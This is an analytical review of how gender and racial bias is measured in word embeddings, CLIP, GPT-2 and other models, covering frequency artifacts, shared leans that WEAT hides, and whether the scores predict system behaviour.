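In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) calculated the single-category score of each of the 100,000 most frequent words in two embeddings, GloVe and fastText, instead of using target word lists. They used the eight female and eight male terms from the 2017 paper. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 774 leaned male, which they describe as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English.

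The male share falls as words become rarer. The published counts overlap, since the top 10,000 words include the top 1,000, but subtracting one count from the next gives separate bands:

| Frequency rank | Male share, GloVe | Male share, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 93% | 83% |
| 101–1,000 | 76% | 63% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 64% | 57% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 54% | 56% |

In GloVe, the rarer words are almost evenly divided. In fastText, the share levels off at about 56 per cent.

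More words lean male than female even when scores close to zero are excluded. Among the top 1,000 words in GloVe, 578 scored beyond 0.2 on the male side and 117 on the female side. The counts were 178 and 37 beyond 0.5, and 49 and 17 beyond 0.8.

Still, only 66 of the 1,000 words scored beyond 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large effect. If the sixteen gender terms were unrelated words with randomly assigned labels, over 100 would do so by chance. The real number is probably lower because the terms come in pairs. "He" and "she" have similar cosines with most words, which keeps the gap between the two lists small. The 77 per cent therefore consists mostly of words whose own lean is uncertain. Many uncertain leans could add up to strong evidence if they were independent, but all of these scores depend on the same sixteen terms.

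Because fastText is less male than GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues also suggest that the representation of women improved between 2014, when the GloVe text ends, and 2017, when the fastText text ends. But the two embeddings differ in training method too, and fastText is slightly more male in the rarest band.

### Parts of speech, topics and emotions

To see what kinds of words lean each way, the researchers took the 10,000 most frequent words on each side and sorted them by part of speech. About four-fifths were nouns in every list. The other main classes were:

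| | GloVe, female | GloVe, male | fastText, female | fastText, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 857 | 495 | 570 | 524 |
| Adverbs | 133 | 45 | 55 | 69 |
| Verbs | 769 | 594 | 482 | 613 |

Only the excess of adjectives among female-leaning words appears in both embeddings. Caliskan and colleagues interpret it as a sign that writers treat women as the exception and so describe them more. In GloVe, only 66 of the 1,000 most frequent male-leaning words are verbs, and over the full 10,000 the female list has more verbs than the male list. Yet in their abstract, they describe the top male words as "typically verbs", which fits a stereotype of men as active.

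To find topics, they took the 1,000 most frequent words associated with each gender that had a significant score of at least 0.5, and used a clustering program to divide each set into eleven groups of similar words. The female groups included beauty, cooking, fashion, health and relationships, and two groups of sexual or obscene words. The male groups included engineering, sports, religion, war and violence, and big technology companies. This method can find associations that no one thought to test. For example, "Asian" fell into one of the female groups of obscene words.

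The topics are more informative than the total count, because a general male offset would not by itself put kitchens on one side and cars on the other. In GloVe, though, words about big technology companies are no more male than ordinary words. Of the 965 such words the researchers examined, half scored beyond 0.2 on the male side and 24 per cent beyond 0.2 on the female side, compared with 50 and 23 per cent of the 10,000 most frequent words. In fastText, the technology words do stand out, since 19 per cent score beyond 0.8 on the male side, against 9 per cent of the 10,000 most frequent words.

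Finally, the researchers compared the scores with people's ratings of nearly 20,000 words on three scales: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much it suggests control). These are the rank correlations with female association:

| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, all rated words | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| GloVe, scores of 0.8 or more in size | 0.17 | −0.16 | −0.28 |
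| fastText, all rated words | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| fastText, scores of 0.8 or more in size | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.09 |

Female-leaning words are on average more pleasant, and male-leaning words are more active and dominant. The correlations are weak but agree in direction, and those computed over all rated words don't depend on the zero point.

### Text without meaning

The male share could fall from common to rare words either because the most common topics are male or because the score itself depends on word frequency. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations.

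They trained GloVe and skip-gram, the version of word2vec that learns to predict a word's neighbours, on the 2021 English Wikipedia, which has about 1.7 billion words. They calculated the undivided association difference of about 222,000 words, using the same sixteen gender terms as before, and grouped the words by frequency. Frequent words leaned male in both embeddings, and rare words leaned female in GloVe.

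Next they put all the words of Wikipedia in random order and trained new vectors on the result. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but makes its neighbours random, so "nurse" is no more likely than "engineer" to occur near "she", and neither word has any real gender association left. A sound measure should therefore give every frequency group an average score of about zero.

Shuffling the text did not remove the pattern. Averaged over five shuffles, the male lean still grew with word frequency in both GloVe and skip-gram, and it was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words again leaned female in GloVe, and slightly male in skip-gram. Since the shuffled text contains no associations, the pattern must come from the method.

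#### How often "he" and "she" occur

The likely cause is that the vectors encode word frequency as well as meaning, and male terms are more frequent than female ones. In Wikipedia, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. The eight male terms together are about three times as frequent as the eight female ones. If frequent words have similar vectors because they are frequent, common words such as "new" and "time" will be closer to "he" than to "she", regardless of how men and women are portrayed in the text.

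Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, examined both parts of this explanation. They drew 500 random pairs of words for each combination of frequencies and found that frequent words had higher cosines with one another than other words did. The cosines still depended on frequency when they shuffled the text, and also in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. By their account, a frequent word in shuffled text appears alongside a broad random sample of the vocabulary. That sample is much the same for all frequent words, so by the end of training little distinguishes their vectors except frequency.

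They then made "he" rarer by deleting random sentences that contained it, until it occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times. "She" stayed at over three million. The remaining sentences with "he" were a random sample of the originals, so the company that the word kept had not changed. The gender scores of several thousand ordinary words, measured against just "she" and "he", nevertheless changed in three ways:

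- **fastText:** words of every frequency moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer. Eventually all of them leaned female.
- **Skip-gram:** only the frequent words moved towards "she".
- **GloVe:** frequent words moved towards "she" and rare ones towards "he", so even the order of the words changed.

With "he" rare enough, GloVe made "war" and "battle" look more female than "hostess", while "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler".

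The fastText result is the constant c of the earlier sections, and a WEAT would cancel it. The GloVe result is a bigger problem because the offset depends on the target word's frequency, so it would not fully cancel in a WEAT that compares frequent words with rare ones.

The list of gender terms may add to the problem. "His" occurs 9.6 million times in Wikipedia and "hers" 5,706 times, but each has a one-eighth weight in its list's average. GloVe tends to give low cosines to pairs of words with very different frequencies, so "hers" may lower the female average for every common word. Dropping "his" and "hers" from the lists and repeating the count of the top 1,000 words would be an easy check.

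#### Counting neighbours instead

As an alternative, Rosati and his co-authors used a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Their version works directly from counts, without vectors:

PMI-based bias = log (share of the words near female terms that are x ÷ share of the words near male terms that are x)

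Suppose 1,000 words appear near female terms, 30 of them "garden", and 3,000 appear near male terms, 60 of them "garden". The word occurs twice as often near male terms, but it makes up 3 per cent of the words near female terms and 2 per cent of those near male terms. The bias is therefore log 1.5, or about 0.41, towards women. Dividing by the total number of nearby words corrects for male terms being more common.

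On the real Wikipedia, this measure showed only a slight male lean in every frequency group. It showed a slight male lean in the shuffled text too, so its zero point isn't perfect either. Because it counts only words that occur near each other, it also misses some associations that an embedding could detect, such as one between "she" and a word that shares many of its contexts but never appears near it.

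### Which findings survive

The shuffling experiment shows that some of the male lean of common words can come from the method, but not how much. Valentini and colleagues call the lean in the shuffled text large based on its effect size, which is the average for a group of words divided by the standard deviation within the group. Shuffling removes the real differences between words, which should reduce that standard deviation, so a large effect size could correspond to a small difference in cosines. To find out how much of the lean comes from the method, one would need to subtract the average for shuffled text from the average for real text, in cosines and at the same frequency. Nobody can do that for the 77 per cent figure without the web pages GloVe was trained on.

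That figure is the least secure of the findings because it depends on the zero point, comes from the embedding with the strongest frequency effect, and is highest for the most frequent words, where the shuffled text also leaned most. The fastText figures don't independently confirm it, since fastText also has a frequency effect.

English text may still be mostly about men. "He" is more than three times as common as "she" in Wikipedia, which is itself evidence of an imbalance, as Valentini and colleagues point out, and anyone can measure it by counting words. A single-category score, however, is supposed to show whether a word's contexts are more like those of men or those of women, which is a different question.

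Bailey and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They compared the frequency ranks of their male and female words and found no significant difference (p = .416). Their figures imply that a randomly chosen male word is more frequent than a randomly chosen female word about 56 per cent of the time. They added that even if male words were more frequent, this would only make the male vectors more precise, which could not explain a systematic male lean unless the error in the female vectors had a direction. The shuffling experiment shows that this error can have a direction.

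Their better defence comes from a check they ran for another purpose, in which they removed "he", "him", "his", "she", "her" and "hers". These pronouns have some of the largest known differences in frequency, yet the lean of the words for people hardly changed without them. Leaving out any single word also made little difference. So frequency probably explains less of their result than of the 77 per cent, though without control words it still isn't clear that the lean is specific to people.

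Word frequency does not explain the link between female words and pleasantness. Among the rated words, more frequent words tend to be more pleasant (a rank correlation of 0.23), and in GloVe they also tend to be more male. Frequency alone would therefore make pleasant words lean male, but they lean slightly female.

#### Rare names and unpleasant words

The same correlation is a problem for tests of race. If pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and GloVe places words of similar frequency near each other, then a rare name will be closer to the unpleasant words than a common name is, even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about people with that name. When one group's names are rarer than the other's, a WEAT doesn't cancel this error, so the difference in frequency appears as a difference in pleasantness.

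The effect also occurs with terms unrelated to gender. When Sosa and his co-authors varied the frequency of "european" while leaving that of "african" almost unchanged, the scores of ordinary words shifted much as they had with "he" and "she". The results were similar for "poor" and "rich". Wolfe and colleagues suspected that the African American names in the ten original tests were rare in the training text. If so, rarity could account for part of the WEAT effect for race, and comparing these names with equally rare European American ones would show how much.

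### Abstract and concrete words

In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) avoid relying on the zero point by asking which words are more male than others. They measured 103,428 English words and phrases in 12 models, from word2vec and GloVe to a recent OpenAI embedding model. In each model, they subtracted the vectors of "woman", "her", "she", "female" and "girl" from those of their male counterparts and averaged the results into one direction. A term's score is its cosine with that direction. Schröder and colleagues proposed this measure in 2021.

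In all 12 models, people tended to rate terms with more male scores as more abstract, on a scale from 1 for abstract to 5 for concrete. The correlation between maleness and concreteness averaged −0.17. The most female tenth of terms had an average rating of 3.42, and the most male tenth 2.83. The correlation was much stronger for phrases (−0.25) than for single words (−0.09). For single words, it explains less than 1 per cent of the variation and was positive in one model.

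Frequency doesn't explain this result. For single words, controlling for frequency left the relationship practically unchanged, at −0.09, and it also held within each fifth of the frequency range. These controls suit the problem that Valentini and colleagues found, because an offset that is the same for all words, as in fastText, can't affect a correlation, and one that depends on the target's frequency, as in GloVe, should largely disappear among words of similar frequency. For phrases, the frequency, length and part of speech of the individual words accounted for about half of the relationship, and the rest remained in 11 of the 12 models. Guilbeault and Desikan also found the pattern in Dutch, Estonian, Mandarin Chinese and Persian.

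Their results for parts of speech only partly match the earlier ones. Verbs were more male than nouns for physical things, which fits the earlier fastText counts but not the GloVe ones. Adverbs were the most male class, whereas the GloVe counts from 2022 had nearly three times as many adverbs on the female side as on the male side. Both results could be right, because the later study averaged the scores of all adverbs on a list of generally known words, while the 2022 study counted adverbs among the most frequent words on each side. But neither result is a good basis for a theory about gender and grammar.

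The study supports a gradient, not a lean of the whole language. Guilbeault and Desikan don't report what share of words is on the male side, and they centre each model's scores on its own average before combining models, which removes any overall lean. The gradient could still help explain the 77 per cent. The most common English words include many abstract ones, such as "of", "which" and "because", and these may lean male both because they are abstract and because they are frequent. Comparing abstract and concrete words of the same frequency in shuffled and unshuffled text would separate the two causes.

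Their best evidence for a lean in one direction comes from pictures. They collected about 11 million Google images for nearly 40,000 search words and used a vision model to classify the faces in them. Of the 1.2 million faces, 67 per cent were male. The vision model may make mistakes, and Google chose which images to show, but unlike a cosine, the share of male faces has a natural midpoint at 50 per cent.

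## Image and language models in which both groups lean the same way

Pictures can also be the targets of an association test. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web images and their captions, turns images and text into vectors in one shared space, so a researcher can compute the cosine between a photograph and the word "wedding", just as with a first name in GloVe. Language models such as GPT-2 compute a new vector for a word each time from the surrounding text, so a researcher has to put the word in a sentence and choose which layer to take the vector from. The formulas for the WEAT effect size and the single-category score are the same for both kinds of model.

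Wolfe and colleagues applied the ML-EAT to image and language models. In several of their results, both target sets lean strongly towards the same attribute while the WEAT effect size is close to zero or changes sign.

### Five tests in CLIP

The CLIP tests used images as targets and words from the 2017 lists as attributes. Wolfe and colleagues ran each test twice, first with the words alone and then with each word added to the phrase "a picture that brings to mind", because CLIP's developers recommend a short phrase over a single word. Asterisks mark significant results.

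| Images (X / Y) | Words (A / B) | WEAT, bare words | X | Y | WEAT, with phrase | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.88* | 0.87* | −1.03* | 1.84* | 1.04* | −0.74* |
| White / Black people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.05* | −1.27* | −1.40* | −1.20* | −0.94* | −0.87* |
| Thin / heavy people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.58* | −0.44 | −0.90* | 1.42* | −0.24 | −0.51* |
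| Men / women | Career / family | 0.46* | 1.66* | 1.54* | 0.29 | 1.25* | 1.09* |
| Science / arts | Male / female | 0.81* | 0.19 | −0.33 | 0.49 | −0.53 | −0.80 |

White and Black people both lean significantly towards the unpleasant words, with bare words and with the phrase. For both groups, the average cosine is lower with the pleasant words than with the unpleasant ones, by about 0.02 with bare words and about 0.01 with the phrase. But the WEAT effect size is 1.05 with bare words, which most readers would take as a large preference for White people, and −1.20 with the phrase, which they would take as an even larger preference for Black people. The difference between the groups is too small to show in averages with two decimal places, and adding six words reversed it.

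The shared lean is clearest for career and family. With the phrase, images of men and women both lean strongly towards career, with scores of 1.25 and 1.09. The WEAT effect size is only 0.29 and not significant. From that number alone, a reader could correctly conclude that CLIP associates men and women with much the same things, but could not tell that both groups lean towards career. Both scores would also be significant in a two-tailed test, unlike the score for old people's names in GloVe. With the same career and family words, female names in GloVe leaned strongly towards family.

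### What the shared lean could mean

The career lean might come from the word lists. The career words include "executive" and "office", and the family words include "children", "wedding" and "cousins". A portrait of one adult, man or woman, looks more like a staff photograph than a wedding photograph. If so, the scores reflect what the pictures have in common and reveal little about how CLIP represents men or women.

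Flowers lean pleasant and insects unpleasant, so the pleasantness word lists don't push every image to the same side. But White, Black, thin and heavy people all have negative scores, with and without the phrase. The words about crime and poverty on the unpleasant list concern people more than flowers, so an offset could affect all pictures of people. The career and family words can't be checked even this far, because Wolfe and colleagues scored no other images against them.

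A set of control images would separate the explanations, as control words would for text.

With the phrase, the career lean is about +0.02 for men and +0.01 for women, before dividing by a standard deviation. If pictures of furniture and landscapes had about the same average lean, the words would be the cause. If their average lean were zero, the lean would have something to do with people, and the next control would be pictures of people whose gender isn't visible. Subtracting the control images' lean gives the numerator of a WEAT with those images in place of Y, so what it measures depends on the choice of controls.

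Researchers can also look for the cause in the training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used image classifiers to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a large public collection of captioned images. How often men and women appeared alongside particular categories in the captions predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in versions of CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on that collection. The accuracy of this prediction doesn't show whether the bias has a constant offset, but the height of the fitted line where men and women appear equally often would estimate that offset directly.

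#### Is a shared lean a bias at all?

*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) argues that a text can be strongly positive or negative without being biased, and that bias exists only if the result changes with the social group. By that definition, the WEAT effect size of 0.29 correctly measures the bias between men and women, and the lean of both groups toward career is irrelevant.

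The definition works only if the comparison includes the right groups. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) reports single-category scores for pleasantness in two versions of CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2. The average z-scores were −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, 0.44 for White men, 0.45 for White women and 1.21 for Asian women. A test that compared only Black women with Black men could find almost no difference, although both are far below the other groups. The other groups serve as controls, so this one-directional bias doesn't depend on the zero point.

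However, the z-scores don't show which groups lean towards unpleasant words. The five values are consistent with a scale on which the six groups in the study average zero, which would put Asian men at about 0.64. Some groups must score below zero on that scale, even if all the original scores were positive.

### Faces that differ in one respect at a time

Photographs of two groups can differ in more than race or gender, so *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* uses 18,000 computer-generated faces. Hausladen and her co-authors produced an Asian, a Black and a White man and woman from each of 100 invented identities, then varied age, smiling, lighting and pose separately.

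The study's main measure is the cosine of a face with a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" minus its cosine with "a photo of a person", rather than a single-category score. The second cosine is subtracted because the groups already differed on the neutral phrase, with Asian women's faces closest to it and Black men's furthest away.

This baseline is useful for the separate cosines in Level 3 of the ML-EAT, but it can't correct a single-category score. If a face has cosines of 0.20 with a pleasant phrase, 0.18 with an unpleasant one and 0.17 with the neutral one, subtracting the neutral value leaves 0.03 and 0.01. The difference between them, which the score is based on, is still 0.02. Correcting an offset in the attribute words requires neutral images instead of a neutral phrase.

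Changes in lighting and pose moved the cosines with positive and negative traits up or down together (correlations of 0.93 and 0.79), so a single-category score would cancel much of their effect. Smiling, by contrast, generally brought faces closer to positive traits and further from negative ones, and it changed the cosines more than age did. If the people in Wolfe and colleagues' pictures weren't smiling, that alone could have moved both racial groups towards the unpleasant words.

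When frowning, Black women had the lowest values of any group on seven of the eight trait dimensions, including both positive and negative "communion" (roughly, warmth and sincerity). Taking the difference between those two cosines would cancel part of that pattern. When smiling broadly, Black women had the highest value of any group for competence. In two collections of real photographs, where expression and lighting varied freely, the distinctive age trends for Black women were no longer evident.

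### GPT-2 and vectors that all point the same way

GPT-2 appears to provide an even better example of a hidden lean than CLIP. Wolfe and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is …" and took the vectors from the model's top layer. These are the results for male and female names with career and family words, in the smallest and largest versions of the model:

| Model | Parameters | WEAT effect size | Male names | Female names | Average cosines |
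|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 124 million | 0.08 | 1.31* | 1.30* | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1.17* | −0.81 | −1.02* | 0.18 to 0.23 |

In the Base model, both sets of names lean strongly towards career, and the WEAT effect size is almost zero. Neither result is reliable, because the cosines in the last column are so high. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of only 11 degrees. Across all ten tests, this model's average cosines lie between 0.97 and 0.99, so the vectors for flowers and insects are almost parallel to those for unpleasant words.

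An embedding whose vectors all point in a similar direction is anisotropic. The usual cause is a few entries that are very large in every vector. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, but without the first entry their cosine would be zero. If the first entry has little to do with meaning, it hides differences in the entries that do.

Such an entry can also create a lean. Suppose the target is (10, 1, 0), a career word is (12, 0, 1) and a family word is (8, 0, 1). The two attribute words differ only in the large entry, and the target's cosines with them are 0.992 and 0.987. This gap is small, but if the cosines vary very little within each list, dividing by their standard deviation gives a high score. Any other target with a similar large entry would get nearly the same score, which may be why male and female names scored 1.31 and 1.30.

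The WEAT would cancel a lean that was exactly the same for every target, but it can't restore distinctions that the large entries obscure. In GPT-2 Base, it showed no significant difference between flowers and insects or between instruments and weapons. Of the ten tests, only the one for mental and physical illness gave a significant result, and its sign was the opposite of the one in GloVe.

GPT-2 XL is only mildly anisotropic, and its cosines vary about as much as those of ordinary word vectors. Eight of its ten WEAT effect sizes are significant and in the expected direction. Here both sets of names lean towards family, although the score for male names isn't significant. The two models learned from the same collection of web pages, so the reversal suggests that the career lean in the smaller model came from the shape of its vectors and not from the text. (Wolfe and colleagues label the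 attributes "work" and "home" for the XL model, so the word lists may also differ.)

Ono and colleagues began whitening by subtracting the average vector from every vector. This step would remove much of the common direction, and repeating the GPT-2 tests after it would show whether any lean toward career remains.

### Learning which direction matters

Cosine similarity gives every entry of a vector the same role, whether or not it concerns the attribute. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, instead trained a small classifier, or probe, to find the direction in a language model's vectors that separates positive from negative. They asked models which of two words was more positive, such as "sad" or "happy", and took the vectors of both words from inside the model. The probe learns a list of weights, θ, so that

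log-odds that the first word is preferred = θ · (vector of first word − vector of second word)

This is a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. The training labels were the model's own answers where those were reliable, and human classifications of the words otherwise.

The probe was tested in thirteen language models on moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and pairs of numbers. The baseline labelled WEAT is actually the numerator of a single-category score: it calculates each word's association difference and picks the word with the higher value. The probe was right 4.4 percentage points more often than this baseline on average, which cut the error rate by 27 per cent. Its advantage was greatest for numbers, at 7.9 points, partly because numbers don't divide into two fixed attribute sets, since 6 is larger than 1 but smaller than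 10.

Next, they applied the trained probes to pairs of countries, religions, political views and jobs. In their results table, European countries beat African ones in ten of the thirteen models, with a win rate of 65.6 per cent in Mistral. They write in the text that nearly all the models preferred African countries, which must be a slip. Fine-tuning on posts from a far-right message board reduced one model's preference for left-wing views from 71.3 to 44.7 per cent, so the probe can detect a change in what a model has learned.

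The probe improves on cosine similarity, but it has a basic limitation as a replacement for the single-category score because its win rate depends only on the difference between two scores. If Europe scores 3 and Africa 2, the predicted probability of preferring Europe is 73 per cent, and it is the same if they score −2 and −3. Like the WEAT, the win rate therefore can't show whether a model associates both continents with positive words, both with negative words, or one with each.

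Tang and colleagues also found that layers 30 to 60 per cent of the way through a model had an average accuracy of 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the other layers. Wolfe and colleagues used GPT-2's top layer, which may have contributed to the poor results in the smaller model.

### Job advertisements, generated videos and reference models

Recent studies still draw conclusions about one target set from a comparison of two. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* infers from its WEAT effect sizes that communal job postings are closer to the female terms than to the male ones "by construction". The effect size doesn't imply this, since both kinds of posting could lean male. The communal postings' single-category scores would show which terms they are closer to, subject to the usual doubts about whether a score of zero means neutral.

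Scoring each group of jobs separately showed a shared lean in videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* used CLIP's image vectors to compare videos of people in various jobs with videos of European Americans and African Americans. Jobs that people associate with White workers, such as lawyer and scientist, leaned towards European Americans, with an average score of 0.93. Jobs that people associate with Black workers, such as bus driver and janitor, leaned the same way, with an average of 0.27. A WEAT would have shown only that the first group leaned further.

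A score of 0.27 doesn't show how many of the bus drivers were White. For doctors, engineers and software developers, human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each job, but the scores towards men were below 0.5. The study's explanation is that work clothes affect the vectors but aren't part of the gender comparison. A score can be small even when almost everyone shown belongs to one group, so counting the people in each group is a better test for systems that produce pictures of people.

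The uncertain zero point also affects the study's warning about prompts meant to reduce bias. These prompts moved videos of janitors and postal workers from the European American side of zero to the African American side, which the study describes as making bias worse. If zero is correctly placed, the bias grew only if the new scores were further from zero than the old ones.

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) uses a reference model as the baseline. It measures how close sentences about a social group are to positive and negative sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy" and "This person is unreliable", and compares the result with the reference model's. This would cancel an offset that both models share, but it would also cancel a shared bias, so the method is better suited to finding what further training changed than to judging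 a model on its own.

### Do the scores predict what a system does?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that WEAT effect sizes usually didn't correlate with the biased behaviour of systems built on the same vectors, according to Katô and Miyao's *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024). But the WEAT and the measure of behaviour often concerned different stereotypes. For example, a WEAT on mathematics and arts might be used to predict errors about doctors and secretaries.

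Katô and Miyao took the words for their association tests from the same data as the behavioural tests, so that both measured the same bias. They found moderate to high correlations for some behaviours and little or none for others. Mismatched words therefore explain only part of the earlier failure.

One of the behavioural tests, WinoBias, measures how well software identifies the person a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, which fits the stereotype. The bias score is the software's performance on stereotypical sentences minus its performance on sentences with the genders reversed.

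Like the WEAT, this score can miss a lean that both groups share. Suppose every occupation leans male, which makes the software 5 points better at sentences with "he" and 5 points worse at those with "she". If each set contains equal numbers of both, neither set's average changes, so the bias score stays the same. A single-category score could measure the shared lean correctly and still fail to predict the bias score. Comparing performance on "he" and "she" sentences would test the single-category score more fairly.

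Further training also weakens the connection. Ghate and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing bias in a language model before fine-tuning did little to prevent discriminatory results afterwards, because the fine-tuning data can introduce its own associations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that different association measures can disagree and that behaviour may stay the same when a score changes.

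#### When the system itself uses cosines

Wolfe and colleagues reply that CLIP is different. To classify an image without further training, CLIP calculates the cosine between the image and each possible label, then converts the cosines into probabilities. A bias in the cosines must therefore affect the output. Small gaps matter because OpenAI's CLIP models multiply the cosines by about 100 before converting them. A gap of 0.01 between two labels makes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 0.02 makes it about 7.4 times as likely. A lean towards career labels has the same effect on the classification whether it began as a bias or an offset.

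An image search engine compares one phrase with many images and returns the closest ones, whereas a classifier compares one image with several labels, as a single-category score does when images are the targets. In the test with bare words, pictures of White people had higher average cosines than pictures of Black people with both the pleasant words (0.16 against 0.14) and the unpleasant ones (0.18 against 0.16). A search for either kind of word would therefore tend to return more pictures of White people. Neither group's single-category score can show this.

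Ghate and colleagues used 25 positive and 25 negative words to calculate a single-category score for each of 1,000 face images per group. For each image, they then retrieved the 500 closest texts from a collection based on about 20,000 words with known pleasantness ratings. Faces with higher scores retrieved more pleasant texts. Across 114 such analyses, which covered both text and image retrieval, the rank correlation averaged 0.83.

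The score and the search results come from the same cosines, so a high correlation is unsurprising. Ghate and colleagues answer that the relationship isn't automatic, because its strength varied between groups. In BLIP-2, for example, the correlation for image searches was only 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men, against 0.86 for White women. That is a reasonable defence, but it concerns how well 50 words represent a much larger vocabulary, not whether the scores predict decisions made by other means.

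Like the earlier correlations, this one doesn't test whether a score of zero is neutral, but the same data could be used to test it because the pleasantness ratings have a neutral midpoint. If the texts retrieved for faces with a score of zero had an average rating close to that midpoint, the sign of the score would be meaningful for this kind of search.
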